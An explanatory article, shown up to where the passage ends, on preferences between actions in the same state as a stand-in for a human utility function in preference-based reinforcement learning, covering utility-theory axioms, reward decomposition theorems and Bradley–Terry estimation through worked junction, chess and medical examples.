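# Preferences between actions in the same state as a stand-in for a human utility function in reinforcement learning

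## What does it mean to prefer one action to another in the same state?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to behave by acting and receiving numbers that grade what it did. Usually an engineer writes a formula for these numbers in advance, which is hard for many tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in busy city traffic, where it is far from obvious what the formula should reward. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person's comparisons replace the formula. The person sees two options and says which is better, and the system uses many such answers to estimate what to aim for.

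In the simplest comparison, a person says which of two actions is better in a given state, and the system records that the preferred action has the higher estimated utility. Utility here means a number for how good the action is by that person's standards. Recording the preference this way assumes quite a lot about the person, starting with the assumption that such a number exists.

### The basic terms, at a junction

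A small example helps explain the standard vocabulary. A robot at a junction has three options. It can stop, which gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. It can take a ledge, which gives a reward of −1 immediately, then 10 if the robot goes carefully or −20 if it hurries. Or it can take a road, which gives a reward of −3 immediately and then a certain 10.

The robot's situation is its *state*, and the things it can do there are its *actions*. At the junction, the actions are stop, ledge and road. Once on the ledge, the robot is in a new state with two actions, going carefully and hurrying. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing what to do in each state, for instance "take the ledge at the junction, and go carefully on it". Some policies give each action a probability instead of specifying a fixed choice. A *trajectory* is the resulting sequence of states and actions, and a *segment*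 is a short piece of one.

The *reward* r(s,a) is the immediate gain from taking action a in state s, not counting anything that follows. For the ledge it is −1. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives the total: −1 + 10 = 9 for the careful walk along the ledge. (Many treatments shrink later rewards by a discount factor. The junction example has none, so every total is a plain sum.)

The *action value* Q(s,a) is the expected (average) total reward from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. It depends on that policy. The ledge has an action value of 9 if the robot then goes carefully, but −1 − 20 = −21 if it hurries. Q* is the action value when the policy from then on is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected total reward. The *state value* V(s) is the expected total reward from s when the policy also chooses the first action, and V* is the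 state value under an optimal policy. From the junction, the robot does best by taking the ledge carefully, so V* there is 9.

The *advantage* A(s,a) is Q(s,a) minus V(s), or how much better or worse the action is than following the policy. Under the optimal policy, the road has an advantage of 7 − 9 = −2. *Regret* is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed, so the road's regret is 2.

| Action at the junction | Reward | Q* | Optimal advantage | Q if the robot will hurry on the ledge |
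|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| Ledge | −1 | 9 | 0 | −21 |
| Road | −3 | 7 | −2 | 7 |

The highest-scoring action depends on the column. Stopping has the highest reward, the ledge the highest Q*, and the road the highest value for a robot in a hurry.

### From a judgement to an inequality

An *action preference* is a judgement that action a is better than action b in state s, written a ≻ b at s. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) adds the state as a subscript to the preference sign, which makes clear that the judgement holds only for that state. Someone who prefers the ledge to the road at one junction may not have the same preference at the next. A person who prefers neither action is indifferent between them.

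A dataset of such judgements is a list of triples, each containing a state, the preferred action and the rejected action. If a person ranks the ledge first, the road second and stopping last, that ranking gives three triples: (junction, ledge, road), (junction, ledge, stop) and (junction, road, stop). A full ranking of k actions gives k(k−1)/2 pairs, but the dataset doesn't have to include them all.

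This format is common outside toy problems. In language model training, as the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes it, the state is a prompt, each action is an entire response, and each record contains the prompt, the better response and the worse one. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the format to robotics. An operator wears a headset that overlays the robot's planned motion on the real workspace, and takes over when the plan looks wrong, for example when the gripper heads for the pot before it has picked up the carrot. While the operator is in control, the policy keeps producing a new plan every half second, each covering a second and a half of movement. The system stores those plans as rejected and what the robot actually did over the same second and a half, from the same physical state, as preferred.

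The designer can make an "action" as long as they like, and here it is thirty consecutive control steps. The operator never states a comparison. The system infers that the operator rejects a plan if they keep hold of the controls while it is displayed, except for the last plan displayed when they let go. The preferred action can also extend past that moment and include a few steps that the policy chose. A triple may therefore reflect much less than a considered judgment by the operator.

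Whatever the triples come from, the next step is the same. It is the rule

a ≻ b at s if and only if U(s,a) > U(s,b),

where the utility U(s,a) is a number attached to taking action a in state s. Read from left to right, the rule turns a judgement into a constraint on U. Read from right to left, it is what makes the whole exercise worthwhile: once the system has an estimate of U, it can predict the person's verdict on pairs that nobody asked about, and it can act by picking the action with the highest number. Whether any U satisfies all of a person's judgements at once is a further question, and since people make mistakes, practical methods let the rule hold only with some probability.

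Wirth and colleagues use "utility" instead of "reward" because the person's standard may drift over time, and because the estimate need not reproduce the person's true reward as long as it leads to the same best policy. They acknowledge in a footnote that their utility function may differ from those in utility theory. A system can therefore have a U that works well enough to get a robot across a junction without having measured anything an economist or a philosopher would call the person's utility.

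### Comparing actions, states and trajectories

Wirth and colleagues distinguish comparisons between actions in the same state, between states, and between trajectories. In their view, these differ mainly in how they divide the work between the person and the algorithm.

Action preferences are hard for a person to give. To compare the ledge with the road properly, the person has to know about the 10 and the 20 further on and have some idea of whether the robot will hurry. If the person has judged with the long run in mind, taking the most preferred action in every state gives the best long-run result, and the algorithm only has to generalise to states that nobody has judged.

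A state preference is a judgement that it is better to be in one state than in another. Wirth and colleagues take this to mean that some action available in the first state is preferable to every action available in the second. They say such judgements are slightly easier to give, because there are no actions to compare, though the person must still foresee how things will go from each state. The judgements are also more informative, since they connect different parts of the state space. But to choose actions from them, the algorithm also needs a model of which action leads where, and at the junction even that is not enough. A robot can still earn 10 whether it is already on the ledge or already on the road, so a person who considers only future rewards is indifferent between the two states. Taking the ledge is still the better action by 2, because getting onto it carries a smaller penalty.

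Comparing trajectories requires the least work from the person, who sees both from beginning to end and doesn't have to forecast anything. But the algorithm must then solve the *credit assignment problem*, which is to work out which steps made the difference. Suppose the person sees the robot take the ledge and hurry, for a total of −21, then sees it take the road, for a total of 7, and prefers the road. That comparison alone can't show whether the mistake was taking the ledge or hurrying on it. The problem gets worse if the trajectories begin in different states, since the better one may simply have had the better start. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could cope with such pairs. Action preferences avoid the problem of different starts because they compare actions in the same state.

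Trajectory comparisons are easier for people to make, and Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) report in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that they are the most common type. Some evidence supports this choice. *AI Alignment* cites 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues in which longer segments were more informative per segment than short ones, and people judged simulated robots more consistently when they saw longer segments. However, Kaufmann and colleagues note that feedback on single steps is much easier to learn from, though often tedious or impractical to give. As a compromise, they mention asking about single steps but grouping several questions from the same episode, so that the person has some context.

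Action and state preferences can both be expressed formally as trajectory preferences. An action preference a ≻ b at s is equivalent to a preference for the one-step trajectory {s, a} over the one-step trajectory {s, b}. A preference for one state over another becomes a set of such comparisons between the best action in the first state and each action in the second. This is why Wirth and colleagues can call trajectory preferences the most general form and build their framework on them.

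This translation can fail when the person is far-sighted. The one-step trajectory {junction, ledge} includes the cost of 1 but ends before the reward of 10. In many methods the utility of a trajectory is the sum of the utilities of its steps, so U behaves like a reward, and a far-sighted person's "ledge ≻ stop" becomes −1 > 0, which is false. If U(junction, ledge) instead includes the future and equals 9, the comparison is correct, but summing U along the whole careful walk gives 9 + 10 = 19, which counts the 10 twice. *AI Alignment* warns in general terms that converting action preferences into trajectory preferences may lose information. In the junction example, the lost information is fairly clearly how far ahead the person was looking.

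### Good moves and good positions

Learning from such judgements is older than its present name. Tesauro (1988), in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, trained a neural network to compare two alternatives and output which one an expert thought was better. The task was backgammon, where an expert picks one move from a set of legal ones, and the method reached much higher levels of play with much smaller networks. Later, a subfield called preference learning developed to study how to predict people's preferences from examples. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently brought preference learning into reinforcement learning in 2011. One group expanded its conference paper into *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012), which set out the action-by-action version in full.

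Fürnkranz and colleagues build on a technique called label ranking. An ordinary classifier assigns one label to each object, whereas a label ranker puts all the labels in order for each object. Here the state is the object, or context, and the actions are the labels. The learner must therefore rank the available actions for any state it meets, and its training examples have exactly the form of the triples above.

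The founders of the approach present ranking actions as a middle way between learning a number for every action and learning only the best one. A system doesn't need a number for every action to act well, since the best action is the best whatever its margin. But learning only the best action leaves no guidance on what to try next. The rule that uses U is therefore an extra commitment, which the founders deliberately left optional by saying that preferences need not take the form of a utility function.

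Their motivating example is an annotated chess game. Chess publishers use a standard set of symbols for commentary. Some grade moves, in six steps from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move. Others grade positions, from a decisive advantage for White through equal chances to a decisive advantage for Black, with a further sign for "unclear". In the game they reproduce, Black is already in difficulties before his thirteenth move. He moves his queen to g6, which the annotator marks "?". Pushing a pawn to a5 is marked "?!" and would have been somewhat better, although White has the upper hand at the end of that line too. Taking on c2 with the knight is marked "??" and loses outright. The annotator has provided three triples from one position (pawn over queen, pawn over knight, queen over knight) without assigning a number to any move or position.

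The pawn move is the best of the three and still leaves Black worse off. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that marks on moves and marks on positions are correlated but not interchangeable. A very good move may be the only one that avoids disaster and still lead to a poor position, while a bad move may miss an immediate checkmate and still leave the player comfortably ahead. A mark on a move is roughly an advantage, and a mark on a position is roughly a state value. This is also why the state has to stay in the triple. An "!" in a lost position and a "?" in a won one can't go on a common scale just because both are marks on moves.

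### Why ask for a comparison and not a score

A person could grade each action out of ten, but people find it hard to keep such grades consistent. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that an absolute rating depends on some baseline in the rater's head, often the behaviour the rater has got used to, while in a comparison the baseline is the other option, which everybody can see. The order of the options is also often obvious even when the differences in value are unclear. In an example from Fürnkranz and colleagues, a corner in football is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but it is hard to say by how much.

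Comparisons have drawbacks too, since each answer carries little information and doesn't show how much better the preferred action is. *AI Alignment* gives an example from Casper and colleagues in which action A always yields 1, while action B yields 10 in 40% of cases and nothing otherwise. Anyone who compares individual outcomes side by side will favour A 60% of the time, although B yields 4 on average. Someone who knew the odds and compared the actions themselves might well choose B, so the stated preference depends heavily on what the person sees.

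The case for comparing actions is strongest where numerical rewards are hardest to justify. Zhao and colleagues (2009) simulated a cancer trial in which virtual patients receive chemotherapy every month for six months. The state consists of the tumour's size and the drug's toxicity to the patient, and the action is the dose. Their method needed a numerical reward, so they chose 15 for a cure and −60 for death. They explain that the penalty is high because most late-stage trials have overall survival as their main endpoint. That justifies a large penalty but hardly explains why it should be 60. Ignoring the smaller terms of the reward, a system that maximises the expected total will accept one more percentage point of risk of death in exchange for an increase of more than four percentage points in the chance of a cure. Probably nobody meant to endorse that trade-off. Treating death as infinitely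 bad would not solve the problem because, as Wirth and colleagues point out, an infinite penalty breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to choose an arbitrary finite figure.

Fürnkranz and colleagues reran the simulation without assigning a number to a patient's death, and compared courses of treatment directly. A course that the patient survives beats one that the patient does not. If the patient survives both, one course is at least as good as the other when its peak toxicity is no higher and the tumour at the end is no larger. They then derived preferences between doses by comparing simulated courses that began with different doses. The rule doesn't rank two courses when one leaves a smaller tumour and the other has lower peak toxicity, or when the patient dies in both, whereas a reward function would have ranked them, rightly or wrongly.

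## When can such preferences be written as an ordering of utilities?

Some sets of preferences can't be represented by utilities, and whether a person's preferences can be depends partly on how the utilities will be used. The conditions are weak if the utilities only need to identify the best action in a state. They are stronger if the utilities will be averaged over uncertain outcomes, and stronger still if a long-run utility must be split into rewards for single steps. All the conditions below assume that the person never answers by mistake.

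### Ranking the actions in one state

The notation a ≽ b at s means "action a is at least as good as action b in state s". *Completeness* means that for any two actions available in s, the person holds that a ≽ b, that b ≽ a, or both if they are indifferent. *Transitivity* means that if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that, for finitely many options, a utility function that orders them exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive.

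We can see why by counting how many actions each action beats. For the person who ranks the ledge over the road and the road over stopping, the counts are 2, 1 and 0, and these can serve as U. If a beats b, then by transitivity a beats everything b beats, as well as b itself, so its count is at least one higher. If the person is indifferent between a and b, both beat the same actions and their counts are equal. By completeness, these are the only cases, so an action with a higher count is always strictly preferred to one with a lower count.

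Preferences must be transitive as well as complete to be represented by a utility function. Suppose someone prefers the ledge to the road, the road to stopping, and stopping to the ledge. They have compared every pair, but a utility function would need U(ledge) > U(road) > U(stop) > U(ledge), which is impossible. Wirth and colleagues overlook this case when they write that a scalar utility always exists provided that no two trajectories are incomparable. Adding up pairwise votes can also hide such a cycle. The label-ranking method that Fürnkranz and colleagues use trains a model for each pair of actions and adds up the models' votes, so every action gets a total whether or not the pairwise preferences form an order.

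The usual argument that a rational person should avoid such cycles is the *money pump*. Suppose someone has A, likes B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, but strictly prefers A to C. They should be willing to swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. They would then have A again, but less money.

The restriction to finitely many actions matters for robots, whose actions are often continuous. For example, an action on the ledge might be a choice of distance from the edge and speed, and the person might always prefer more distance, however small the difference, and use speed only to break ties. These preferences are complete and transitive, yet no real-valued U represents them. Each distance would need its own separate interval of utilities, and there are too many distances for all those intervals to fit on the number line. So with continuous actions,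 the preferences also have to be continuous in a suitable sense.

A utility function of this kind is *ordinal*, meaning that only the order of its values matters. The counts (2, 1, 0), the long-run totals (9, 7, 0) and the numbers (1000, 1, −5) all represent the person's ranking at the junction equally well. Any strictly increasing transformation of U preserves the ranking. Because every judgement compares actions within one state, the transformation can differ between states. Someone could multiply the utilities at the junction by a thousand, leave those on the ledge unchanged, and still match every judgement. This freedom causes problems later, when a system uses the numbers for more than ranking.

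### Actions as gambles

When an action has uncertain consequences, knowing how a person ranks the outcomes doesn't settle how they would rank the actions. Four outcomes are possible at the junction: a careful walk along the ledge (total 9), the road (7), stopping (0) and a hurried walk along the ledge (−21). Suppose the robot hurries half the time. The ledge then averages −6, which is worse than stopping. Replacing the totals with the ordinal utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the ledge now averages 1.5 and stopping gets 1, so the ledge ranks above stopping.

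John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's solution, from the 1940s, was to start from preferences between gambles, or *lotteries*. Write pL + (1−p)M for a lottery that leads to L with probability p and to M otherwise, where L and M may be lotteries themselves. Their axioms are:

- Completeness and transitivity, now for all lotteries.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is some probability p at which the person is indifferent between M and pL + (1−p)N.
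- Independence: L ≽ M if and only if (1−p)L + pN ≽ (1−p)M + pN, for any N and any p below 1.

Continuity requires a break-even point. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) illustrate independence in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* with a coin that has already been tossed but whose result is still hidden. Heads gives the person N whatever they choose, and tails gives them whichever of L or M they chose. The choice matters only if the coin landed tails, so it should follow the person's preference between L and M.

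By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility u on outcomes such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. At the junction, we can construct u by giving the careful ledge walk, the best outcome, a utility of 1 and the hurried one, the worst, a utility of 0. The utility of the road is then the probability of the robot going carefully at which the person finds the ledge exactly as good as the road. Such a probability exists by continuity. For someone who cares only about the average total, it is 14/15, since 14/15 × 9 + 1/15 × (−21) = 7. The utility of stopping, found the same way, is 0.7 for that person.

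Independence justifies averaging utilities because it lets the person swap any part of a lottery for something they like equally well. In a lottery with equal chances of the road and stopping, the person can replace the road with its equivalent ledge gamble, and stopping with its own. The result is a single gamble on the ledge in which the robot goes carefully with probability ½ × 14/15 + ½ × 0.7, or about 0.82. This probability is the lottery's utility, which is therefore the average of the utilities of the road and stopping.

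A more cautious person might accept the ledge over the road only if the robot were at least 99% certain to go carefully. They rank the four outcomes in the same way, but for them the road has a utility of 0.99. Unlike the ranking, the scale therefore measures how much risk a person would take to get from one outcome to another. Only its zero and unit are arbitrary. Multiplying the first person's utilities by 30 and subtracting 21 gives the original totals, and any other positive multiple plus a constant would represent the same preferences.

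Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning reduces each trajectory to a number, then reduces each probability distribution over trajectories to an average. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms justify averaging some number attached to each trajectory, but they don't guarantee that this number is the total reward an engineer had in mind. A dataset of action preferences doesn't normally contain the comparisons needed to find the number either. When a person says "ledge over road", they compare two gambles whose odds the environment and the robot have already fixed, and nobody varies those odds to find the point where the person is indifferent.

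People also violate the axioms, sometimes for defensible reasons. The best-known violation of independence is the Allais paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents with a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, a person decides between a certain $2,400 and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. In the second, those 66 tickets pay nothing either way, and the person decides between $2,400 on each of the remaining 34 and $2,500 on 33 of them with nothing on the last. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. The first preference requires 0.34u(2400) > 0.33u(2500) + 0.01u(0) and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function u fits both. People who choose this way can explain that a one-in-a-hundred risk of nothing feels worse when the alternative is a sure thing.

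Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them is acceptable. A doctor who refused any added risk of death, however small, for any improvement in the chance of a cure would violate it. Representing that doctor's preferences would require the infinite penalty that breaks the standard algorithms. The encyclopedia defends continuity with the example of people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 but will cross a street to pick up a $10 note.

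Safety limits are a more practical problem, because many engineers would set one without suspecting that it conflicts with expected utility. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that the goal of maximising one expected reward while keeping another above a threshold can violate both independence and continuity. Suppose a person at the junction wants the highest expected total, provided that the chance of a hurried ledge walk is at most 10%. If the robot hurries 20% of the time, the ledge averages 3 but breaks the limit, so the person prefers stopping. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the robot takes the road instead. A coin flip between the road and the ledge averages 5 and meets the limit, because the chance of a hurried walk falls to 10%. A coin flip between the road and stopping averages only 3.5, so the person now prefers the flip that includes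 the ledge. Independence requires the preference to stay the same, so no expected utility can represent this person's preferences.

### Splitting utility into rewards

The axioms so far give each whole trajectory a utility, but they don't connect the utilities of trajectories that share steps. A designer can always define the reward for the latest step as the trajectory's utility with that step minus its utility without it. Bowling and colleagues observe that this makes it trivially true that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal, which is Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*. But a reward defined this way may depend on everything that happened earlier. An ordinary reward r(s,a) depends only on the current state and action, and getting one requires further axioms.

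Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh begin with *memorylessness*, the requirement that how the robot reached a state must make no difference to what the person prefers to happen next. Formally, let τ be a trajectory that ends in state s, let L and M be lotteries over what happens from s onwards, and let τ·L mean τ followed by L. Memorylessness then requires that τ·L ≽ τ·M if and only if L ≽ M.

Someone who wants a robot to inspect both kinds of route would violate this. At the second of two junctions, they prefer the road if the robot took the ledge at the first, and the ledge if it took the road. Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar case, from earlier work by Abel and colleagues, in which the acceptable policies are those that act differently in two states. A triple records the state and the two actions but not the earlier route, so this person's answers on different days would look contradictory.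 The designer can fix this by adding the previous route to the state description, but only if they know that the route matters.

With memorylessness, the utility of a step t followed by a trajectory τ takes the form

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ),

where r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier on everything that follows. The reasoning is short. After step t, the person ranks lotteries over the future just as they would have without it. Two von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities that give the same ranking can differ only by a positive multiple and a constant. The constant is r(t), and the multiple is m(t).

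To get a plain sum, every multiplier must equal 1, which requires *additivity*. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that their axiom is hard to interpret, but their appendix gives an alternative, used together with memorylessness, that is easier to grasp. It concerns two beginnings that end in the same state and two continuations from that state. The person must be indifferent between two coin tosses. One yields either the first beginning with the first continuation or the second beginning with the second continuation, and the other swaps the continuations.

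Suppose the robot makes two trips to deliver medicine, ignoring which routes it takes. The first successful delivery is worth 10, whichever trip it happens on, and a second is worth only 4. The person always wants the second trip to succeed, so memorylessness holds, with a multiplier of 0.4 after a success. One coin toss gives either two successes or two failures, for an average of 7. Another gives one success and one failure, in either order, and is worth 10 either way. Additivity requires the person to be indifferent between the two tosses, but this person much prefers the second, which guarantees one delivery.

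A trajectory's utility is the sum of its rewards if and only if additivity holds along with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. An empty trajectory, in which nothing happens, then has a utility of 0, so the designer can still multiply every reward by a positive constant but can no longer add a constant to every reward. Methods that add up U(s,a) along a trajectory assume that these conditions hold, usually without asking the person anything that would test them.

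Under Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's strongest condition, *path-obliviousness*, a trajectory's utility depends only on the state where it starts, s, and the state where it ends, s′. The utility is φ(s′) − φ(s), where φ, the *potential*, assigns a number to each state. They give chess, tennis and freestyle swimming as examples, in contrast to gymnastics and diving, where the manner of the performance matters. If the ledge and the road at the junction lead to the same place, a person who values the careful ledge walk at 9 and the road at 7 violates path-obliviousness, though their preferences can still be additive.

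Bowling and colleagues replace memorylessness and additivity with a single axiom that allows for discounting. They call it *temporal γ-indifference*. For any step t and any two lotteries A and B over histories, the person must be indifferent between

1/(1+γ) (t·A) + γ/(1+γ) B and 1/(1+γ) (t·B) + γ/(1+γ) A,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on t. In plainer terms, putting step t in front of both A and B shrinks the strength of the preference between them by the factor γ.

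For example, let the step t be a wait at the junction with zero reward. The first coin toss gives either a wait followed by the careful ledge walk, or the road at once. The second gives either a wait followed by the road, or the careful ledge walk at once. If γ is 1, the person is indifferent between the tosses. If γ is 0.9, they prefer the toss that offers the better route at once, by 7.65 to 7.55. The unequal weights in the axiom cancel exactly this difference.

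The *Markov Reward Theorem* states that a person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if they follow the expected value of a utility u with u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every step t and history h. Setting γ to 1 everywhere gives additivity, and allowing it to be any positive number gives memorylessness. The medicine example satisfies the theorem's conditions, with γ at 0.4 after a success. Preferences about a vaccine whose second dose is worth more once the first has arrived would not satisfy them, because γ would be above 1, but those preferences can still be memoryless.

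Risk aversion can be harder to accommodate. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty on the variance of the total is large enough, the best plan is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. No reward that depends only on the current step can make this plan best unless the state includes the first reward.

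Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers r and γ from a person's preferences. It ranks each single step t and each step taken twice in a row, t·t. For each of these, it finds the probability at which the person is indifferent between that option and a gamble between the best and worst options. It uses these probabilities to compute utilities u, then sets γ(t) to u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. In the medicine example, one delivery is worth 10 and two are worth 14, so γ is 0.4. These questions are more elaborate than "ledge or road?", and a collection of same-state comparisons will rarely answer them.

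A system that only has to copy the person's favourite action can avoid most of this. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that, for any policy that picks one definite action in each state, a reward of +1 for that action and −1 for any other makes the policy optimal. But this reward discards the person's preferences among the other actions. At the junction, it gives the road and stopping the same reward, though the person clearly prefers the road.

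### A summary of choices, or their cause

Each of these theorems shows that there are numbers that fit the person's preferences, but not that the numbers correspond to anything in the person. "Utility" can mean either a summary of what someone chooses or a quantity in the person that causes the choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call the corresponding views behaviourism and mentalism. Behaviourists hold that preferences only redescribe behaviour, while mentalists hold that preferences are as real as electrons, which also cannot be observed directly.

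Whether the completeness axiom holds depends on what "prefer" means. If it means choosing, the axiom holds automatically, because the person always ends up choosing something. If it means judging one option better, the axiom can fail, because the person may have no judgement to report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. A labelling screen with only two buttons records a preference even from people who have no view.

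Dietrich and List argue for mentalism on the grounds that the best theories of choice all include something that plays the role of preference, and that other sciences provisionally accept the unobserved things in their best theories as real. They also argue that a science's evidence can differ from its subject matter. Archaeologists dig up pots to learn about the people who used them, and choices can likewise be evidence about a mind.

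This makes it reasonable to believe that people have preferences which explain what they do, but it gives much less support to any particular utility function. The counts 2, 1 and 0 fit the ranking at the junction perfectly, but that doesn't show that the person has those numbers in their head. *Rejecting Representationalism*, by Meacham and Weisberg, goes further and argues that theorems of this type can neither define a person's utilities nor justify the rule of maximising expected utility.

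The two readings differ in an example from Amartya Sen that Dietrich and List discuss. A dinner guest who likes large apples is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and politely takes the medium. When the large apple is no longer on offer, the guest takes the small one. No ordering of the apples fits both choices. They do fit an ordering of apples in particular social settings, or a taste for large apples limited by a rule of politeness. The choices alone can't show which explanation is right, but the two explanations make different predictions about what the guest would say if asked and do when alone.

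Calling an action preference a *proxy* for utility assumes that utility causes choices, or at least that it is something more than the choices themselves. If utility only summarises choices, it consists of the preferences, and a system can go wrong only by recording too few of them or generalising badly. Wirth and colleagues seem to treat utility as a cause, since they call the learned utility a "surrogate" and allow that the expert's true reward may depend on more than the current step. But they require only that the learned utility lead to the same best policy, which a summary of choices could also do. If utility is a cause, preferences are evidence about it and can mislead. For example, a system that learned the guest's tastes at the dinner party would buy the wrong apples when it did the guest's shopping.

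## How are utilities estimated from comparisons?

People make mistakes and change their minds, so a real dataset can contain both answers to the same question. Suppose someone compares the ledge with the road 100 times and chooses the ledge 88 times. No utility function is consistent with all 100 answers. The usual solution is to let the utilities determine how likely each answer is, then find the utilities that make the recorded answers most likely.

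### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard formula for these probabilities is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rate sports teams from their results. For two actions in one state, it is

P(a ≻ b at s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(s,a) − U(s,b)])),

where β is a positive number called the *scale parameter*. The right-hand side is the logistic function, written σ, of β times the utility gap. It equals ½ when the gap is zero and approaches 1 as the gap grows.

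If the ledge's utility exceeds the road's by 2 and β is 1, the person prefers the ledge with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. A gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 4 gives 98%, so mistakes are more common when the utilities are closer. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes this pattern as perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology. It holds both for judging which of two sounds is louder and for choosing between bets.

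The scale parameter β describes how reliably the person picks the better action. Their choices are close to random when β is near zero and almost always correct when it is very large. Kaufmann and colleagues call β the rationality coefficient, although a rational person can also make mistakes when the information is poor, such as when judging from a blurry video.

### Where the formula comes from

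In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each option gives a person a momentary impression, equal to a fixed utility plus a random error, and that the person chooses the option with the stronger impression. The ledge wins if

U(ledge) + ε(ledge) > U(road) + ε(road).

This leads to the Bradley–Terry model if the errors are independent and follow the *Gumbel* (or double exponential) distribution, in which an error falls below x with probability exp(−e⁻ˣ). The density is bell-shaped, with a longer tail on the right.

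Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof. A Gumbel error is the same thing as −log T, where T is a random waiting time with an exponential distribution and an average of 1. Since U − log T = −log(T·e⁻ᵁ), the stronger impression belongs to the option with the shorter wait T·e⁻ᵁ. The comparison is now a race between two alarm clocks that ring at random, the ledge's at an average rate of e^U(ledge) and the road's at an average rate of e^U(road). The chance that one such clock rings first is its share of the combined rate:

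e^U(ledge) / (e^U(ledge) + e^U(road)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(ledge) − U(road))).

With a gap of 2, the ledge's clock runs e² ≈ 7.4 times as fast as the road's, so it wins 7.4 of every 8.4 races, or 88%. Halving the size of the errors has the same effect as doubling the gap, so β is the inverse of the size of the errors.

Pairwise answers can't confirm that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution. Yellott shows that other distributions give exactly the same probabilities for pairs, and that identifying the Gumbel requires choices among three or more options. Thurstone used normally distributed errors, which give slightly different probabilities. If the ledge beats the road 88% of the time and the road beats a third route 88% of the time, the ledge should beat the third route 98.2% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model and 99.1% under Thurstone's. Telling the two models apart would take a lot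 of answers, and Yellott reports that both fitted a large collection of pairwise data published in 1969 very well. The Bradley–Terry model is popular largely because its formula and gradient are simple.

### Fitting utilities to the answers

To fit the model, a system minimises the *cross-entropy loss*

L(U) = −Σ log σ(β[U(s,a⁺) − U(s,a⁻)]),

which adds up one term for each recorded triple, with a⁺ the preferred action and a⁻ the rejected one. The utilities with the lowest loss are those that make the recorded answers most probable, so this is a *maximum likelihood* estimate. For the 100 answers about the ledge and the road, with β = 1 and an estimated gap of d, the average loss per answer is

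−0.88 log σ(d) − 0.12 log σ(−d).

The average logistic loss has slope σ(d) − 0.88 with respect to the utility gap d, so it is lowest when the predicted probability σ(d) matches the observed 88%. The estimated gap is therefore log(88/12) ≈ 1.99.

Most systems reach the minimum by gradient descent, a series of small downhill steps. Each step raises the ledge's utility and lowers the road's by the step size times the shortfall, which is the observed 88% minus the current prediction. If both utilities start at 0, the prediction is 50% and the shortfall is 0.38. With a step size of 1, the utilities move to 0.38 and −0.38, so the gap is 0.76 and the prediction is 68%. The second step widens the gap by about 0.40 to 1.16 and raises the prediction to 76%. The steps keep shrinking, and the gap settles at 1.99.

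If all 100 answers favour the ledge, the slope of the loss is σ(d) − 1, which is never zero. Increasing the gap always lowers the loss, so the estimate keeps growing as long as training continues. With the same step size, it reaches about 7.6 after a thousand steps and 14.5 after a million, so its value depends mostly on when training stops.

Unanimous answers are common because often only one person judges a pair, and only once. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that datasets for language models often contain only N/2 comparisons for N responses. Estimating a separate score for every response would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons. By contrast, a public arena that ranks chatbots had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models.

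Systems rarely store a separate utility for each action. They compute it from features, such as a path's width and the height of the drop beside it, so that an answer about one ledge also informs the estimates for other ledges. In a language model, a neural network computes the utilities. The estimates can still grow without limit if some set of weights on the features ranks every recorded pair correctly, because each doubling of the weights lowers the loss further. A penalty on large values or a hard cap stops this growth, but the designer's choice of penalty or cap then partly determines the size of the gaps between utilities.

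### What determines the size of a gap

An ordering contains no magnitudes. The estimate of 2 comes from the 12 answers in favour of the road and the assumption that links such answers to the size of the gap. If someone with the same ordering never chose the road by mistake, the estimate would keep growing as they answered more comparisons, even if they thought the ledge only slightly better.

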